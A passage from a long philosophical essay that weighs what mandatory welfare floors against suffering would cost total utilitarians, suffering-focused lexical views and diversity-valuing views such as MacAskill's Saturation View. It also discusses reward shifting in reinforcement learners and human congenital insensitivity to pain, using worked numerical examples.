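In an example with invented numbers, a utilitarian faction holds 60% of all resources, and one point of value is the happiness that 1% of all resources can produce. Complying with the zero floor uses 0.5% of the faction's share, a loss of 0.3 points. Without a floor, the other factions would use 2% of their 40% to produce suffering, which is as intense per unit of resources as the utilitarians' happiness. That would subtract 0.8 points. If the floor prevents all of this suffering and nothing else about the other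 factions matters to the utilitarians, their future is worth 59.7 points with the floor and 59.2 without it. The value cost is about −0.8%, so the floor benefits them.

The sign depends on who holds the resources and on how efficiently the others would produce suffering:

| Case | Lost to compliance | Suffering prevented | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.3 | 0.8 | +0.5 |
| Suffering is ten times as intense per unit of resources | 0.3 | 8 | +7.7 |
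| Suffering is a tenth as intense per unit of resources | 0.3 | 0.08 | −0.22 |
| Utilitarians hold 95% of resources | 0.475 | 0.1 | −0.375 |

The energy efficiency of pain matters here, although it did not matter when utilitarians controlled everything. If D is greater than H, as it could be if Shulman's symmetry fails, a small amount of optimized suffering can cancel a large amount of hedonium. If Knutsson is right that the units have no clear meaning, the figures in the third column are undefined, and a total utilitarian cannot say whether the floor is a gain.

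Most accidental suffering would probably take much more energy to produce than the illustration assumes. Shulman's essay starts from the idea that future computers could run copies of animal nervous systems on far less energy than the animals use. If so, wild animals on a settled planet would produce far less suffering per joule than hedonium would produce pleasure. Someone who wants hedonium might therefore judge that preventing wild-animal suffering isn't worth even the modest resources needed to comply with a welfare floor.

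Digital minds could produce suffering far more efficiently. The Center for Reducing Suffering argues that intense suffering seems to have helped animals survive and might also help future beings that have to compete, including beings designed to be as motivated as possible. Total utilitarians therefore have most to gain from a mandatory welfare floor for other people's digital minds, a benefit they would not get from a promise that binds only themselves.

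### Total utilitarians who are not hedonists

Not all total utilitarians think welfare consists of pleasure. Preference utilitarians think it consists of getting what one wants, and others count achievement, knowledge or friendship as parts of a good life, whether or not they feel good. For these people, it matters whether the floor applies to felt experience or to welfare as they define it. A mountaineer may badly want to finish a painful climb, and a preference utilitarian can regard the painful hours as good for the climber overall. Only a floor on felt experience would forbid those hours.

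The suffering-focused side would presumably insist on defining the floor by felt experience. Preference utilitarians can still get most of what they want, because nearly all the minds in a settled universe would be new, and their creators can give them strong preferences that they can satisfy without pain. The floor would restrict existing people who love painful pursuits, but they would use a tiny fraction of the resources.

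A total utilitarian who values achievement could lose more from a floor. This view is linear, so the best plan devotes everything to whichever kind of life yields the most value per unit of resources. Suppose, using invented figures, that the best life with one agonizing struggle is worth 100 and the best painless life, which uses the same resources, is worth 95. The floor then reduces total value by 5%, even though it removes only an hour or so of pain from each life. If the painless life is worth 100 or more, the floor loses nothing. It isn't obvious which is true, because nobody has tried to design the best possible painless life, and people who are sure that great achievements require agony are judging from lives in which pain was unavoidable.

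### Suffering that no happiness can offset

Total utilitarians usually assume that enough happiness can outweigh any suffering. Some utilitarians have recently rejected this assumption for the worst suffering while keeping the rest of the theory. They point out that welfare can be added up even if it is not a single number. Suppose a pair (E, W) describes each future, where E is the amount of extreme suffering and W is the balance of all other welfare. The pair for two groups combined is the sum of their Es and the sum of their Ws. The future with the smaller E is better, and W matters only if the Es are equal. This ranking treats everyone alike and counts everyone's welfare, but no increase in W can make up for an increase in E. Philosophers call such a ranking lexical because it works like the order of words in a dictionary.

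Those who accept this view appeal to what a self-interested person would choose. Many people think they would refuse decades of the worst possible torture, however long the bliss that followed. Alexander admits in *Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism* that this is intuitive, and compares it to refusing to trade a loved one for any sum of money. The Center for Reducing Suffering adds that calling a mix of agony and bliss satisfying on balance means overriding the victims, some of whom say that nothing could compensate for what they feel.

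Alexander nevertheless thinks the view fails because its supporters face a dilemma. If what matters is how intense the suffering is, they must prefer a billion people, or even a trillion, whose suffering is just short of extreme to one person whose suffering is extreme. If instead many smaller pains can add up to the threshold, then once the world reaches it, no amount of joy can justify one more pain, even one as small as stepping on a Lego brick. Whether someone may accept a poke with a paperclip in return for ice cream could then depend on whether someone three galaxies away has broken a leg. Alexander concludes that this version is a more complicated form of negative utilitarianism.

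A supporter of the lexical view replied in the comments that the dilemma uses a bad model. They said that suffering just short of extreme may feel radically different from extreme suffering, and that a series of ever smaller improvements might never cross the gap, just as subtracting a third from one, then a ninth, then a twenty-seventh, and so on, never gets down to 0.2. The arithmetic is correct, but it shows only that ever smaller steps can fall short. An hour of torture can be shortened in equal steps until nothing is left, and a burn can be cooled in the same way. The reply therefore depends on a sudden change in how pain feels somewhere along the way, and the supporter gives no evidence of one.

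On either view in this debate, the best feasible future contains no extreme suffering, so imposing the zero floor or the extreme-suffering floor loses no value compared with that future. The views differ in practice when other people would cause extreme suffering. In the illustration above, an ordinary total utilitarian would give up at most 0.8 points to prevent the suffering. If some of that suffering were extreme, someone with the lexical view would give up all 60 points of happiness to prevent it.

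The same would be true of a utilitarian who thinks that an hour of agony can in principle be offset, but only by more happiness than the reachable universe can hold. Both would also oppose expansion if they could not rely on the floor. Alexander makes the related complaint that the lexical view favours extinction as long as there is any chance of extreme future suffering.

Alexander's case of the billion people also shows a weakness in the extreme-suffering floor. Settlers could obey it and still fill their worlds with minds whose suffering is just below the limit, which a total utilitarian would count as a disaster. The zero floor would prevent this, and a total utilitarian would lose hardly any more value under the zero floor than under the extreme-suffering floor.

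## What it costs to replace suffering that does useful work

Useful suffering, which a total utilitarian might tolerate, matters to other expansionists too. Filling galaxies with anything, whether hedonium, forests or cathedrals, takes minds that build, explore and compute, and some of them may do the job better if they feel pain when they are damaged. A welfare floor that forbids useful pain could therefore make this work require more resources.

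### Suffering subroutines

A subroutine is a part of a program that does one job for the rest, such as sorting a list. Tomasik uses "suffering subroutines" for small agents within a larger system that might themselves be seen as suffering to some degree. Reducing Suffering's *What Are Suffering Subroutines* adds that people usually mean components too simple to speak up for themselves. The most worrying candidates are reinforcement learners, programs that try actions, receive a number called a reward after each one, and gradually favour the actions that bring more reward. Tomasik thinks an advanced civilization might run such learners on a massive scale because they are useful, and that they might resemble the pain programs in our brains closely enough to count as suffering. Any advanced AI could contain them, even one whose only goal is to make paperclips, since it would still need robots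 to look after the factories.

Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, compares subroutines that suffer to pollution. The economist Ronald Coase pointed out that the victims of pollution can pay the polluter to stop. Similarly, negative utilitarians might compensate other factions for using algorithms that don't suffer, "even if they're slightly costlier". In return, they would give up stars and planets that they would otherwise have had some chance of controlling. Tomasik doesn't estimate how much costlier these algorithms would be, and the total cost depends on that.

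It also depends on which processes count as minds. An operating system sometimes shuts down a program before it has finished, which frustrates the program's "goal" in a very thin sense. If that is suffering, Reducing Suffering concedes that eliminating it seems impossible without giving up computation altogether, so anyone who needs computers would have to give up nearly everything to meet the zero floor. Tomasik is unsure how much he cares about such processes, and would weight each one by how well the concept of suffering fits it. Weights are enough for adding up harms, but a floor needs a cut-off, so the rest of this section assumes one that exempts the simplest processes and covers sophisticated learners.

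### Adding a constant to every reward

If a learner suffered because its rewards were negative, preventing the suffering would take almost no effort. Suppose a mining robot receives −10 whenever it breaks a drill and 0 otherwise. Its designer adds 11 to every reward, so that a broken drill brings +1 and any other moment brings +11.

This makes no difference to what the robot should do, provided its task never ends. Let γ, the discount factor, be a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a reward is worth if it comes one step later. The value of a state is the expected sum of all later rewards, each discounted for its delay:

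V = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Adding c to every reward adds

c + γc + γ²c + … = c / (1 − γ)

This amount is the same for every state and every policy (a rule for choosing actions), so whichever policy was best before is still best. With γ = 0.99 and c = 11, the value of every state rises by 1,100, and the robot has exactly as much reason as before to look after its drill.

Adding the same constant to every reward can still slow down learning. In *Reward Centering*, Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) trained a program to accept or reject jobs arriving at a set of servers, and added −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to all its rewards. The best policy was the same in all five versions, but a standard learning method behaved very differently across them. This happens because the values of all states share a large constant. In a three-state example with γ = 0.99, the values are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. The learner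 has to learn the common 100 separately for each state, and small errors in it can hide the differences that matter. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025), which tests a remedy on simulated robots and Atari games, also notes that only the part of the value that varies between states helps a learner improve.

The remedy is to estimate the average reward and subtract it from each reward as it arrives. Naik and colleagues found that, with this change, the program learned about equally well whatever constant they had added. Subtracting the average takes little extra computation, but it makes some of the numbers negative again. If the mining robot's rewards average +10.5, a broken drill worth +1 enters the learning rule as −9.5. Anyone who thinks that negative numbers hurt would have to say whether they mean the rewards the machine receives or the numbers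 its learning rule uses.

### When the agent can end the task

The result fails if the agent's choices affect how long the task lasts. When a task ends after T steps, adding c to each reward adds c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) to the total, which grows with T. A positive shift therefore favours policies that drag things out. Naik and colleagues give the example of an agent that loses one point for every step until it reaches a goal. Adding one point makes all policies equally good, and adding two reverses the task:

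| Reward per step | Best policy |
|---|---|
| −1 | reach the goal as fast as possible |
| 0 | any policy at all |
| +1 | never reach the goal |

A designer can fix this by giving the agent an extra reward of c/(1 − γ) when it finishes. This replaces the bonuses the agent gives up by stopping, so the total addition is again c/(1 − γ) for every T. With γ = 0.99 and a shift of 2, the agent would receive 200 extra points at the goal, and the fastest route would again be the best. The fix takes some care from the designer but almost no resources.

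The shifted agent may not feel any better. Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, finds it absurd that the difference between happiness and suffering could depend on a minus sign, which inside a computer is only a different string of 0s and 1s. He quotes the computer scientist Lenhart Schubert, who pointed out that a robot whose behaviour is unchanged would still yell for help when injured, so its pain would not seem to have gone away.

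Tomasik suggests that a bad experience is one the agent tries to escape and to avoid in future. He finds this more plausible than putting the neutral point where an agent would be indifferent between continuing and ending its life. That alternative fits the mathematics, since it is where the sign of the rewards starts to affect behaviour, but he would still feel the difference between pleasure and pain if he knew exactly when he was going to die. The test he prefers still leaves hard cases. For example, a program that balances a pole could equally well be seeking a balanced pole or avoiding a fallen one.

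The cheapest change is also the least convincing, because if a shift leaves everything the agent does intact, there is little reason to think it has removed any suffering. Changing whatever makes pain painful might also change how well the agent works. Painless workers still might not cost more, because two machines can behave alike but differ internally in ways that affect how they feel, though nobody knows which differences those are.

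### Gradients of bliss and pain that overrides

Under Pearce's "gradients of bliss", a worker's worst moments would have to feel good and still steer it away from damage, which takes more than rescaling the numbers. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, doubts that this is safe for creatures like us. Gwern imagines a mind for which running across burning sand to reach water feels good, because running is the right thing to do. If the water isn't there, or the sand is hotter than expected, nothing corrects the mind's plan, because its feelings follow the plan. It might run in circles until it was crippled and enjoy every step. In Gwern's account, pain is a crude but reliable signal of the body's state, and it has to be forceful because we would otherwise talk ourselves into ignoring it.

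The best evidence on replacing useful pain comes from the surgeon Paul Brand, who spent years trying to build an artificial substitute for people who had lost the ability to feel pain through leprosy or diabetes. His gloves and socks measured heat and pressure and warned the wearer of danger. Patients ignored the warnings when stopping was inconvenient. When the system gave them electric shocks instead, some switched it off, did the dangerous thing, and switched it back on.

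telotortium (2020) posted Gwern's argument as *Pain Is the Only School-Teacher* on the forum Hacker News, where one commenter imagined people who feel everything on a scale from 0 to 2 instead of −1 to 1. If a burn took them from their usual 1 down to 0, and relief then took them up to 2, they might burn themselves again and again for the sake of the relief. But the positive scale is not to blame. Burn and relief average 1, the same as staying at the baseline, and on the old scale −1 and +1 average 0, which is also the same as staying at the baseline. Any temptation comes from making relief too rewarding, and it is equally strong on both scales.

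Brand's patients show that a damage signal is of little use if the person can ignore it. They give less support to the second step of Gwern's argument, that a signal nobody can ignore is thereby painful because pain consists of an unwelcome demand on our attention. Some neuroscience gives this step some support. Shriver's *The Asymmetrical Contributions of Pleasure and Pain To Animal Welfare* reviews cases in which brain damage removed the unpleasantness of pain but left the sensation. Patients said they still felt pain but no longer minded it. Monkeys with damage to a related area could still identify painful stimuli but stopped trying to avoid them. Pleasure and desire are much easier to separate. Rats with damage to the motivational system still made pleased faces when given sugar but did nothing to get it. In mammals, at least, it seems hard to remove the suffering and keep the avoidance.

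Pain overrides bad decisions in brains that evolved, but even those brains have other ways to do it. Gwern mentions that people can starve themselves to death but can't stop their own hearts by deciding to, so the heartbeat is protected without pain. An engineer could protect a robot's arm in the same way, with a motor that cuts out when a joint overheats and a cutoff the robot can't disable. One of the forum commenters similarly suggested that animals that reason might need to sense damage and respond reliably, but not to feel pain.

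A cut-out applies its limit regardless of what else is at stake. A person with a trapped hand can, as a last resort, saw it off despite the pain. A robot with a fixed limit would stay trapped unless it had an override, which it might misuse as Brand's patients misused their switch. A painless worker may therefore need better sensors, more planning or closer supervision. These are the likely sources of extra cost, but they are engineering problems and might have cheap solutions.

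Gwern's case also rests on how much each human has to learn within one lifetime. Software can learn once and pass the result on to its copies. Tomasik suggests something like this for video-game characters, which could learn before the game goes on sale and afterwards only carry out what they had learned. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training a worker normally takes as much computation as one working life, and that painless training takes a thousand times as much. If a million copies share the training, the painless method adds about 0.1% to the computation each copy uses over its working life. Explorers who keep meeting new dangers would benefit less, because they have to go on learning.

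The other option is to use workers that feel nothing, which every floor allows. Tomasik applies the principles of laboratory-animal welfare, which would mean replacing learners that resemble feeling animals with other algorithms, using fewer of those that remain, and treating them more gently. How far replacement could go is uncertain. Tomasik also thinks consciousness may be useful for planning and self-modelling. If so, the most capable workers would be the hardest to replace with unfeeling ones.

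### People who feel no pain

A few people are born unable to feel pain, and many of them come to serious harm. *Clinical and genetic characteristics of three patients with congenital insensitivity to pain* pools 181 patients with an inherited condition that prevents them from feeling pain or sweating. Of these, 64% had broken bones or deformed joints, and 24% had recurrent or severe infections. According to *Multidisciplinary Approach for Dental Management of Congenital Insensitivity to Pain with Anhidrosis*, nearly 20% of patients in earlier observations died before the age of three, but outcomes have since improved considerably with early diagnosis and careful monitoring.

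Missing pain is only part of the reason, since a child who can't sweat may also die of overheating. Of the 181 patients, 89% had recurrent fevers, and many had intellectual disabilities, which could make accidents more likely. A boy described in *Optical genome mapping identifies a homozygous deletion in the non-coding region* is a clearer case, because his condition affects pain without that syndrome's other problems and his early development was normal. Hot liquid burned his face, neck and body at 15 months, apparently without hurting him. He later tapped his head and bit himself, and had several skull fractures that he did not feel. *Spectrum of neuropathic skeletal injuries in children* covers ten children treated at two Paris hospitals, six of whom had congenital insensitivity to pain. It describes how minor accidents cause injuries that nobody notices, which can lead to severe disability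 without treatment.

Some people manage much better. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) describes a Scottish woman, Jo Cameron, who came to doctors' attention at 66 because she needed nothing stronger than paracetamol after a hand operation that is normally very painful. She has two genetic changes that weaken FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a cannabis-like substance the body makes. One is a common variant of the FAAH gene, and the other is a missing stretch of DNA in a neighbouring gene that the researchers named FAAH-OUT. Her blood anandamide level was 70% higher than the average of four other people.

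Cameron scored 0 out of 21 on a standard anxiety questionnaire and 0 on a depression questionnaire. She said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident, and that very hot chillies gave her only a "pleasant glow". But she often smelled her own flesh burning before she noticed a burn, and one of her hips had degenerated severely without hurting. She also had memory lapses, such as losing words mid-sentence. Gwern adds that she broke an arm as a child and got no treatment until it had set at an odd angle, and that she took in foster children who stole her savings. Even so, Habib and colleagues describe her as fit, active and happy, and she had raised two children.

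Cameron's life shows that a person can reach her late sixties with very little pain or anxiety, but we can't infer from one case how most people with her genes would fare. Medical journals report unusual patients, and hospitals see those who get hurt, so people who cope well may never appear in the figures. Habib and colleagues suspect that others with the condition remain undiagnosed. Cameron also had modern surgery to repair damage she hadn't felt. A settler far from a hospital would lack that option, while a robot might replace the damaged part.

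More importantly, these people lost pain from bodies and brains that had evolved to rely on it, and none of them received a substitute. Their injuries are evidence about removing pain without replacing it, but a welfare floor would leave designers free to build a replacement. Brand's gloves came closest to testing one, and they failed partly because the wearer could turn them off.

### How much output falls

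Suppose that workers take up a share s of all resources and that everything else goes to whatever the expansionist values. If painless workers need a fraction q more to do the same work, they use an extra sq, and the share left for valued things falls from 1 − s to 1 − s − sq. The fraction of output lost is

sq / (1 − s)

If workers take 5% of resources (s) and painless ones need 20% more (q), replacing them takes an extra 0.01 of all resources, which is about 1% of the 0.95 previously left for other uses. The values of s and q here are invented, since nobody has measured either for a civilization of this kind.

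| Share of resources at work (s) | Extra resources for painless work (q) | Output lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 20% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 100% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 80% | 20% | 80% |

For someone with linear values, the share of output lost is also the share of value lost. In the second row, about 1.06% more resources would make up for the loss, so Tomasik's negative utilitarians would have to give the expansionist roughly one star for every 94 it already had.

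The first row might describe a finished universe of hedonium, which needs little work beyond repairs. The formula does not fit an expansionist who values the workers for their own sake, as one might in a civilization of explorers or scientists. If every mind there needed 20% more resources, the same resources would support 1/1.2 as many minds, or about 17% fewer.

A milder floor could make q smaller. The extreme-suffering floor still allows ordinary pain, and brief pain may be enough for much of the learning that pain makes possible. Gwern describes an Italian family, the Marsilis, who feel pain only for a moment. They break bones and get scars, but they avoid the worst injuries of people who feel no pain. But under the whole-life floor, the owner of a subroutine built only to do one painful calculation might have to keep it running afterwards so that it feels pleasure, which could take more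 resources than a painless design. Tomasik imagines a law that lets a robotics company use a painful algorithm only if it can show an ethics committee a clear need. Such exemptions would spare the company the most expensive replacements, but the zero floor allows no exemptions.

The loss is larger early on because the first settlers put nearly all their resources to work making more machines and workers, which leaves little to cover the extra resources that replacing suffering requires. In the formula, s is close to 1 and the denominator is close to 0. With q at 20%, output falls to zero when s reaches about 83%, and above that the settlers can't do all the planned work.

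Painless workers can be slower, however. If every job takes 20% more resources, growth that would have taken 10,000 years takes about 12,000. A linear expansionist loses almost nothing from a 2,000-year delay, because so few galaxies move out of reach in that time. The loss could be much larger if a rival ignores the welfare floor. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two groups start out equal, and that one doubles its resources every year with painful workers while the other takes 1.2 years with painless ones. After 12 years, the first group has grown 4,096-fold and the second 1,024-fold. An expansionist could therefore lose most of the unclaimed territory by keeping the floor alone, but would lose only a little time if its rivals kept it too.

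## Views that value diversity

People who value diversity want the minds in a settled universe to differ from one another. A galaxy of painless machines looking after endless copies of one blissful mind would disappoint them, though it would suit many total utilitarians. How much they would lose under a welfare floor depends on which differences they care about. Some want as many kinds of good experience as possible and see no value in a new kind of agony. Others want variety of every kind and would count the end of misery as a loss. Dyson's principle of maximum diversity could fit either view, because the stress and tragedy he expected might be part of what makes a universe interesting or just an unwelcome consequence of making it so.

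### The monoculture problem

The Saturation View is the most developed theory about the variety of good experiences. MacAskill published it in *The Saturation View* (Forethought, April 2026), a draft that grew out of joint work with Christian Tarsney. The draft begins with two imaginary futures of equal size. In Variety, a vast number of people lead very good lives that differ enormously. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety.

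MacAskill thinks Variety is better, but two principles that almost all theories of population ethics share imply the opposite. Under Pareto, if the same people exist in two worlds, and some are better off in one and nobody is worse off there, that world is better. Under Anonymity, two worlds with the same number of people at each level of welfare are equally good. Suppose everyone in Variety were raised to the welfare of its best-off member, with their lives as different as before. By Pareto, the resulting world is better than Variety. It has the same welfare levels as Homogeneity, so by Anonymity those two are equally good, and Homogeneity is therefore better than Variety.

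With digital minds, people could search for the design that yields the most welfare per unit of resources and run it everywhere. They have never faced this choice before, because nobody could copy a life. Most theories would recommend running that one design everywhere, which MacAskill calls the monoculture problem.

MacAskill argues for variety partly by comparison with other goods. The first carving of Michelangelo's *David* seems to matter more than its thousandth replica. Chappell, in *Value Holism*, makes a similar point about goods within one life, where the value of having a child may depend on whether one already has a child. MacAskill also asks what you would choose if you could live for an extraordinarily long time. He thinks most people would prefer a range of wonderful experiences to the single best one on repeat, even if they were guaranteed never to feel bored.

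Paolo Lammens, commenting on MacAskill's forum post *The Saturation View* (2026), replied that nobody can really imagine that guarantee, and that people instead picture the repetition, feel the boredom that the example rules out, and then count variety twice. This objection considerably weakens the argument from long lives. It weakens the argument from the statue less, since people can prefer the original to a replica without finding the replica dull. Anyone Lammens persuades returns to total utilitarianism, under which the zero floor sacrifices almost no value.

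### How the Saturation View works

MacAskill pictures all possible types of experience as points in a landscape, with similar types close together. A type covers what an experience is like, including what it is about and whether it is visual or auditory, calm or exciting, simple or complex. It does not cover how good the experience is, so a mediocre bicycle ride and a glorious one can be the same type.

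Each good experience adds *intensity* to its own point and to nearby points, in proportion to its welfare. A saturation function φ converts the total intensity at a point into *illumination*. φ is concave, so each extra unit of intensity adds less illumination than the one before, and illumination never exceeds a fixed limit. MacAskill compares this to a colour wheel under an array of tiny lights. The first few experiences of a kind brighten their patch noticeably, but after a billion near-duplicates, another hardly changes it.

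Bad experiences have their own intensity and illumination, which MacAskill calculates separately. The value of a world is

V = ∫ C(s) φ(I⁺(s)) ds − ∫ C(s) φ(I⁻(s)) ds

where I⁺(s) and I⁻(s) are the good and bad intensity at point s, and C(s) is the most value that point can contribute.

A toy version in the Forethought draft has nine cells, and most experiences count towards neighbouring cells as well as their own. A single type of experience can count towards at most six cells, so even endless copies of it have a total value below 6, while a varied world can approach 9.

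A zero floor makes I⁻ zero everywhere, which removes the second integral and leaves the first unchanged. Someone with this view would welcome that, so the floor constrains the view only if some type of good experience can't occur without suffering. Relief, for example, requires something to be relieved from, and the joy of being rescued from a ledge may require the distress of being stranded there.

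Even then, the loss can be smaller if experiences capture some of the value of others like them. If a painless climb feels much like a dangerous one, it provides part of the value lost by forbidding the dangerous climb. The loss is greater for good experiences that require suffering and resemble no experience without it.

### Nine regions, one of them painful

A worked example shows the size of the loss. It uses invented numbers and the saturation function from the toy version, φ(x) = x/(1 + x), and assumes no spillover between regions.

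An expansionist has 81 units of good intensity to spread over nine regions. If each region gets nine units, each has an illumination of φ(9) = 0.9, for a total of 8.1. The ninth region contains the joy of rescue, which always brings a pain of intensity 1. This pain subtracts φ(1) = 0.5, so the future is worth 8.1 − 0.5 = 7.6.

Under the zero floor, the ninth region stays dark. The 81 units go to the other eight, which get 10.125 each and reach an illumination of 0.91. The total is 7.28, so the value cost is 1 − 7.28/7.6, or about 4%.

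To make up that 4%, the expansionist would need almost twice as many resources as before, because regions near their ceiling gain very little from each extra unit. Each of the eight regions would have to reach 0.95, which takes 19 units per region, or 152 in all.

The result depends on how pain counts. Opening the ninth region adds only about 0.82 to positive value, since the other eight can use its resources nearly as well. If the pain subtracts more than that, the expansionist would leave the region unopened anyway. MacAskill considers three ways to treat negative value. It could add up without limit, as in total utilitarianism, saturate exactly as positive value does, or saturate at a lower bound further from zero than the upper bound.

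| How pain counts | Value with the ninth region open | Value cost of the zero floor |
|---|---|---|
| Saturates, same ceiling as good | 7.6 | 4% |
| Saturates, ceiling 1.5 times as high | 7.35 | 1% |
| Saturates, ceiling twice as high | 7.1 | none |
| Adds up without limit | 7.1 | none |

In the last two rows, 7.28 is the best the expansionist can do with or without a floor.

The results above assume that any amount of the joy brings the same amount of pain. If a smaller amount of the joy brought proportionately less pain, the expansionist would put only two or three units into the ninth region, where the first units add the most value. The floor would then reduce the value the expansionist can achieve by about 6% in the first row and more than 5% in the last. So with linear pain, the floor causes no loss only if nobody can have a small amount of the joy with a proportionately small amount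 of pain.

Wealth matters too. The next table treats the pain as negligible and shows how much worse off civilizations of different sizes are after losing one region in nine.

| Units per region before the loss | Value cost | Extra resources that would make it good |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| 1 | 5.9% | 14% |
| 9 | 10.1% | no amount |
| 90 | 11.0% | no amount |

A small civilization can move its resources to other regions that are still far from full. A rich civilization gains little by doing this, because it has nearly filled those regions already and the total value of all eight cannot exceed 8.

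On the Forethought draft's figures, a settled universe would be closest to the first row, and a person with this view would behave almost like a total utilitarian. The draft suggests that the landscape may hold trillions of trillions of distinct types of experience, and that half-saturating one type might take trillions of trillions of trillions of copies. Half-filling the landscape would then take around 10⁶⁰ experiences. At Bostrom's rate of 10³⁸ lives per century in the Virgo Supercluster, with ten billion experiences in each life, that would take a trillion centuries. But MacAskill offers the figures only to illustrate how the view could work, and nobody has a way to count types of experience.

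A raised floor might also sacrifice little value for a different reason. To avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, MacAskill assumes that barely pleasant experiences can illuminate only a small part of the landscape. He argues that a bicycle ride can be barely pleasant but a flash of creative insight cannot, and he sees no reason to think that many types of experience exist only in the barely pleasant range. If so, a floor slightly above neutral rules out very little variety. Lammens objected that this assumption is ad hoc, and that dull lives could just as well come in more varieties than wonderful ones. If Lammens is right, a raised floor would sacrifice more value. On either account, a floor far above neutral could sacrifice a lot, because it would also forbid quiet moods such as wistfulness.

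### Whole lives or single experiences

The items in the landscape could be experiences, whole lives, or both in two stages, and the formula doesn't specify which. This choice may matter more for the zero floor than the shape of φ does.

If experiences count, the mountaineer's hour on the ledge with a shattered leg is one bad item, and the good hours are many separate good ones. The zero floor removes the bad item. If lives count, the mountaineer's life is a single good item, and the agony isn't counted as a separate bad one. The zero floor then removes a good and unusual kind of life, along with every other kind that includes a bad moment, and practically every life anyone has lived includes one. What remains might still be vast, but on a view that counts lives, avoiding the suffering adds no value. The whole-life floor would remove nothing of value on such a view, because it forbids only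 lives that already count as negative.

MacAskill leans towards counting experiences or other single events when measuring diversity. He points out that if we counted lives instead, it could be better to help people with very unusual lives than people with common ones, even if the people with common lives were worse off and would benefit more. Someone who agrees with him would lose little of what they value by accepting a zero floor.

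A similar choice arises within a single moment, since a floor can apply to the whole moment or to each experience in it. MacAskill describes having a creative insight during a headache as two atomic experiences that form one composite. The zero floor applies to the moment as a whole, so it allows this composite as long as the insight outweighs the headache. It therefore allows many bittersweet types of experience. But it would also allow a moment of ecstasy mixed with slightly less agony, if such a thing is possible, and people who give priority to preventing suffering would probably want to rule that out.

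A commenter on the forum version of *The Saturation View* raised a possible worry by imagining beings with enormously complex lives, full of very good and very bad experiences that almost cancel out. If no two of these lives are alike, their value never saturates, and enough of them could outweigh any number of excellent lives. This follows if saturation applies to whole lives or composites of experiences. If it applies to separate experiences, the bad ones count against the total as fully as the good ones count for it.

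### Cheap suffering

If pain saturates, extra pain of a familiar kind barely matters. Suppose a region already holds 99 units of some agony, so that its negative illumination is φ(99) = 0.99. Another 900 units raise this to φ(999) = 0.999, which lowers the value of the world by 0.009. A pleasure of 0.01 units, in a region where nobody has felt anything before, raises the value of the world by 0.0099, so it outweighs an added agony 90,000 times as large.

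MacAskill calls this the "cheap suffering" problem and considers his view's handling of very bad worlds the strongest argument against it. Tobias Häberli thought MacAskill had still understated the problem. Häberli wrote that torture is no less bad for the victim when similar torture has already happened to someone else.

MacAskill answers that any view with a limit on badness has a similar problem once it ranks gambles by their expected value. Suppose the universe is equally likely to be empty or already full of suffering. Someone offers to add one barely happy life if it is empty, and a trillion suffering lives if it is full. With a limit on badness, the trillion lives may make the full universe hardly any worse, so the gamble looks good. Without a limit, however, a minuscule chance of enough suffering outweighs a near-certain utopia. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents*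 raises the same dilemma and concludes that nobody should try to rank futures by formula.

MacAskill's preferred fix is to set the limit so low that only astronomical numbers of near-identical sufferers would approach it. That makes the problem rare, but a civilization that fills galaxies is one of the few places where such numbers could occur.

It is also uncertain whether variety makes suffering worse. MacAskill compares Diverse Hell, where everyone suffers a distinctive torture, with Uniform Hell, where everyone suffers the worst of those tortures. He has a weak intuition that Diverse Hell is worse. A commenter called JKM did not share this intuition and just wanted less suffering. In his follow-up post, MacAskill allowed for a variant with many types of good and only one type of bad. Under this variant, variety no longer makes suffering worse, but additional pain still adds little badness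 once there is enough of it.

How much an expansionist loses under a welfare floor depends partly on how much weight they give to suffering. If pain saturates, a pain of intensity 4 in the nine-region example subtracts 0.8, less than the 0.82 that the ninth region adds. An expansionist who counts pain this way would therefore accept four times as much pain as in the original example, while one for whom pain adds up without limit would refuse even the original amount.

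The other effect concerns suffering that other people cause. If a floor removes 900 of 999 units of some agony, it achieves nine-tenths of the value that full removal would have for a total utilitarian, but less than 1% of the value it would have for someone with a saturating view. For the latter, more than 99% of the value comes from removing the last 99 units. So this expansionist would gain a lot from perfect enforcement but almost nothing from good enforcement.

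If enough distant aliens already suffer in the same way, even perfect enforcement of a welfare floor here adds almost no value. Häberli found it strange that the value of our actions should depend on facts we can't check. The same problem arises for good experiences. In an infinite and sufficiently varied universe, every region may already be full, so expansion would gain nothing and the value cost would be zero divided by zero. MacAskill suggests counting each addition to a full region as an infinitesimal improvement.

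### Variety of any kind

Other people want different things to exist whether or not those things are good. The economist Martin Weitzman worked out one way to measure this. In *On Diversity* (Weitzman 1992), he built the diversity of a collection out of the distances between its members. As Dowden (2011), in *An axiomatic approach to diversity*, states the rule, the diversity V of a collection S is

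V(S) = max over i of [ V(S without i) + d(i, S without i) ]

Here d(i, S without i) is the distance from item i to the nearest remaining item. A single item has a diversity of zero, and a pair's diversity is the distance between its members. Losing an item therefore always reduces diversity by at least its distance from the nearest remaining item, and often by exactly that distance.

Dowden works through an example with three items, two of which are 2 apart while the third is 21 from both. The diversity of all three is 2 + 21 = 23. If the close pair are joy and contentment and the distant item is despair, losing contentment reduces diversity by only 2, to 21. A zero floor that forbids despair would reduce it by 21, to 2, which is a 91% loss of value.

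Losing an item can also reduce diversity by more than the item's distance from its nearest neighbour. In another of Dowden's examples, three items are separated by distances of 8, 13 and 21, and the collection has a diversity of 29. Losing one of the items that is 8 from its nearest neighbour leaves a pair 13 apart, so diversity falls by 16, to 13. Dowden notes that the measure sometimes gives the same score to collections that intuition ranks differently, so these figures should be treated mainly as illustrations.

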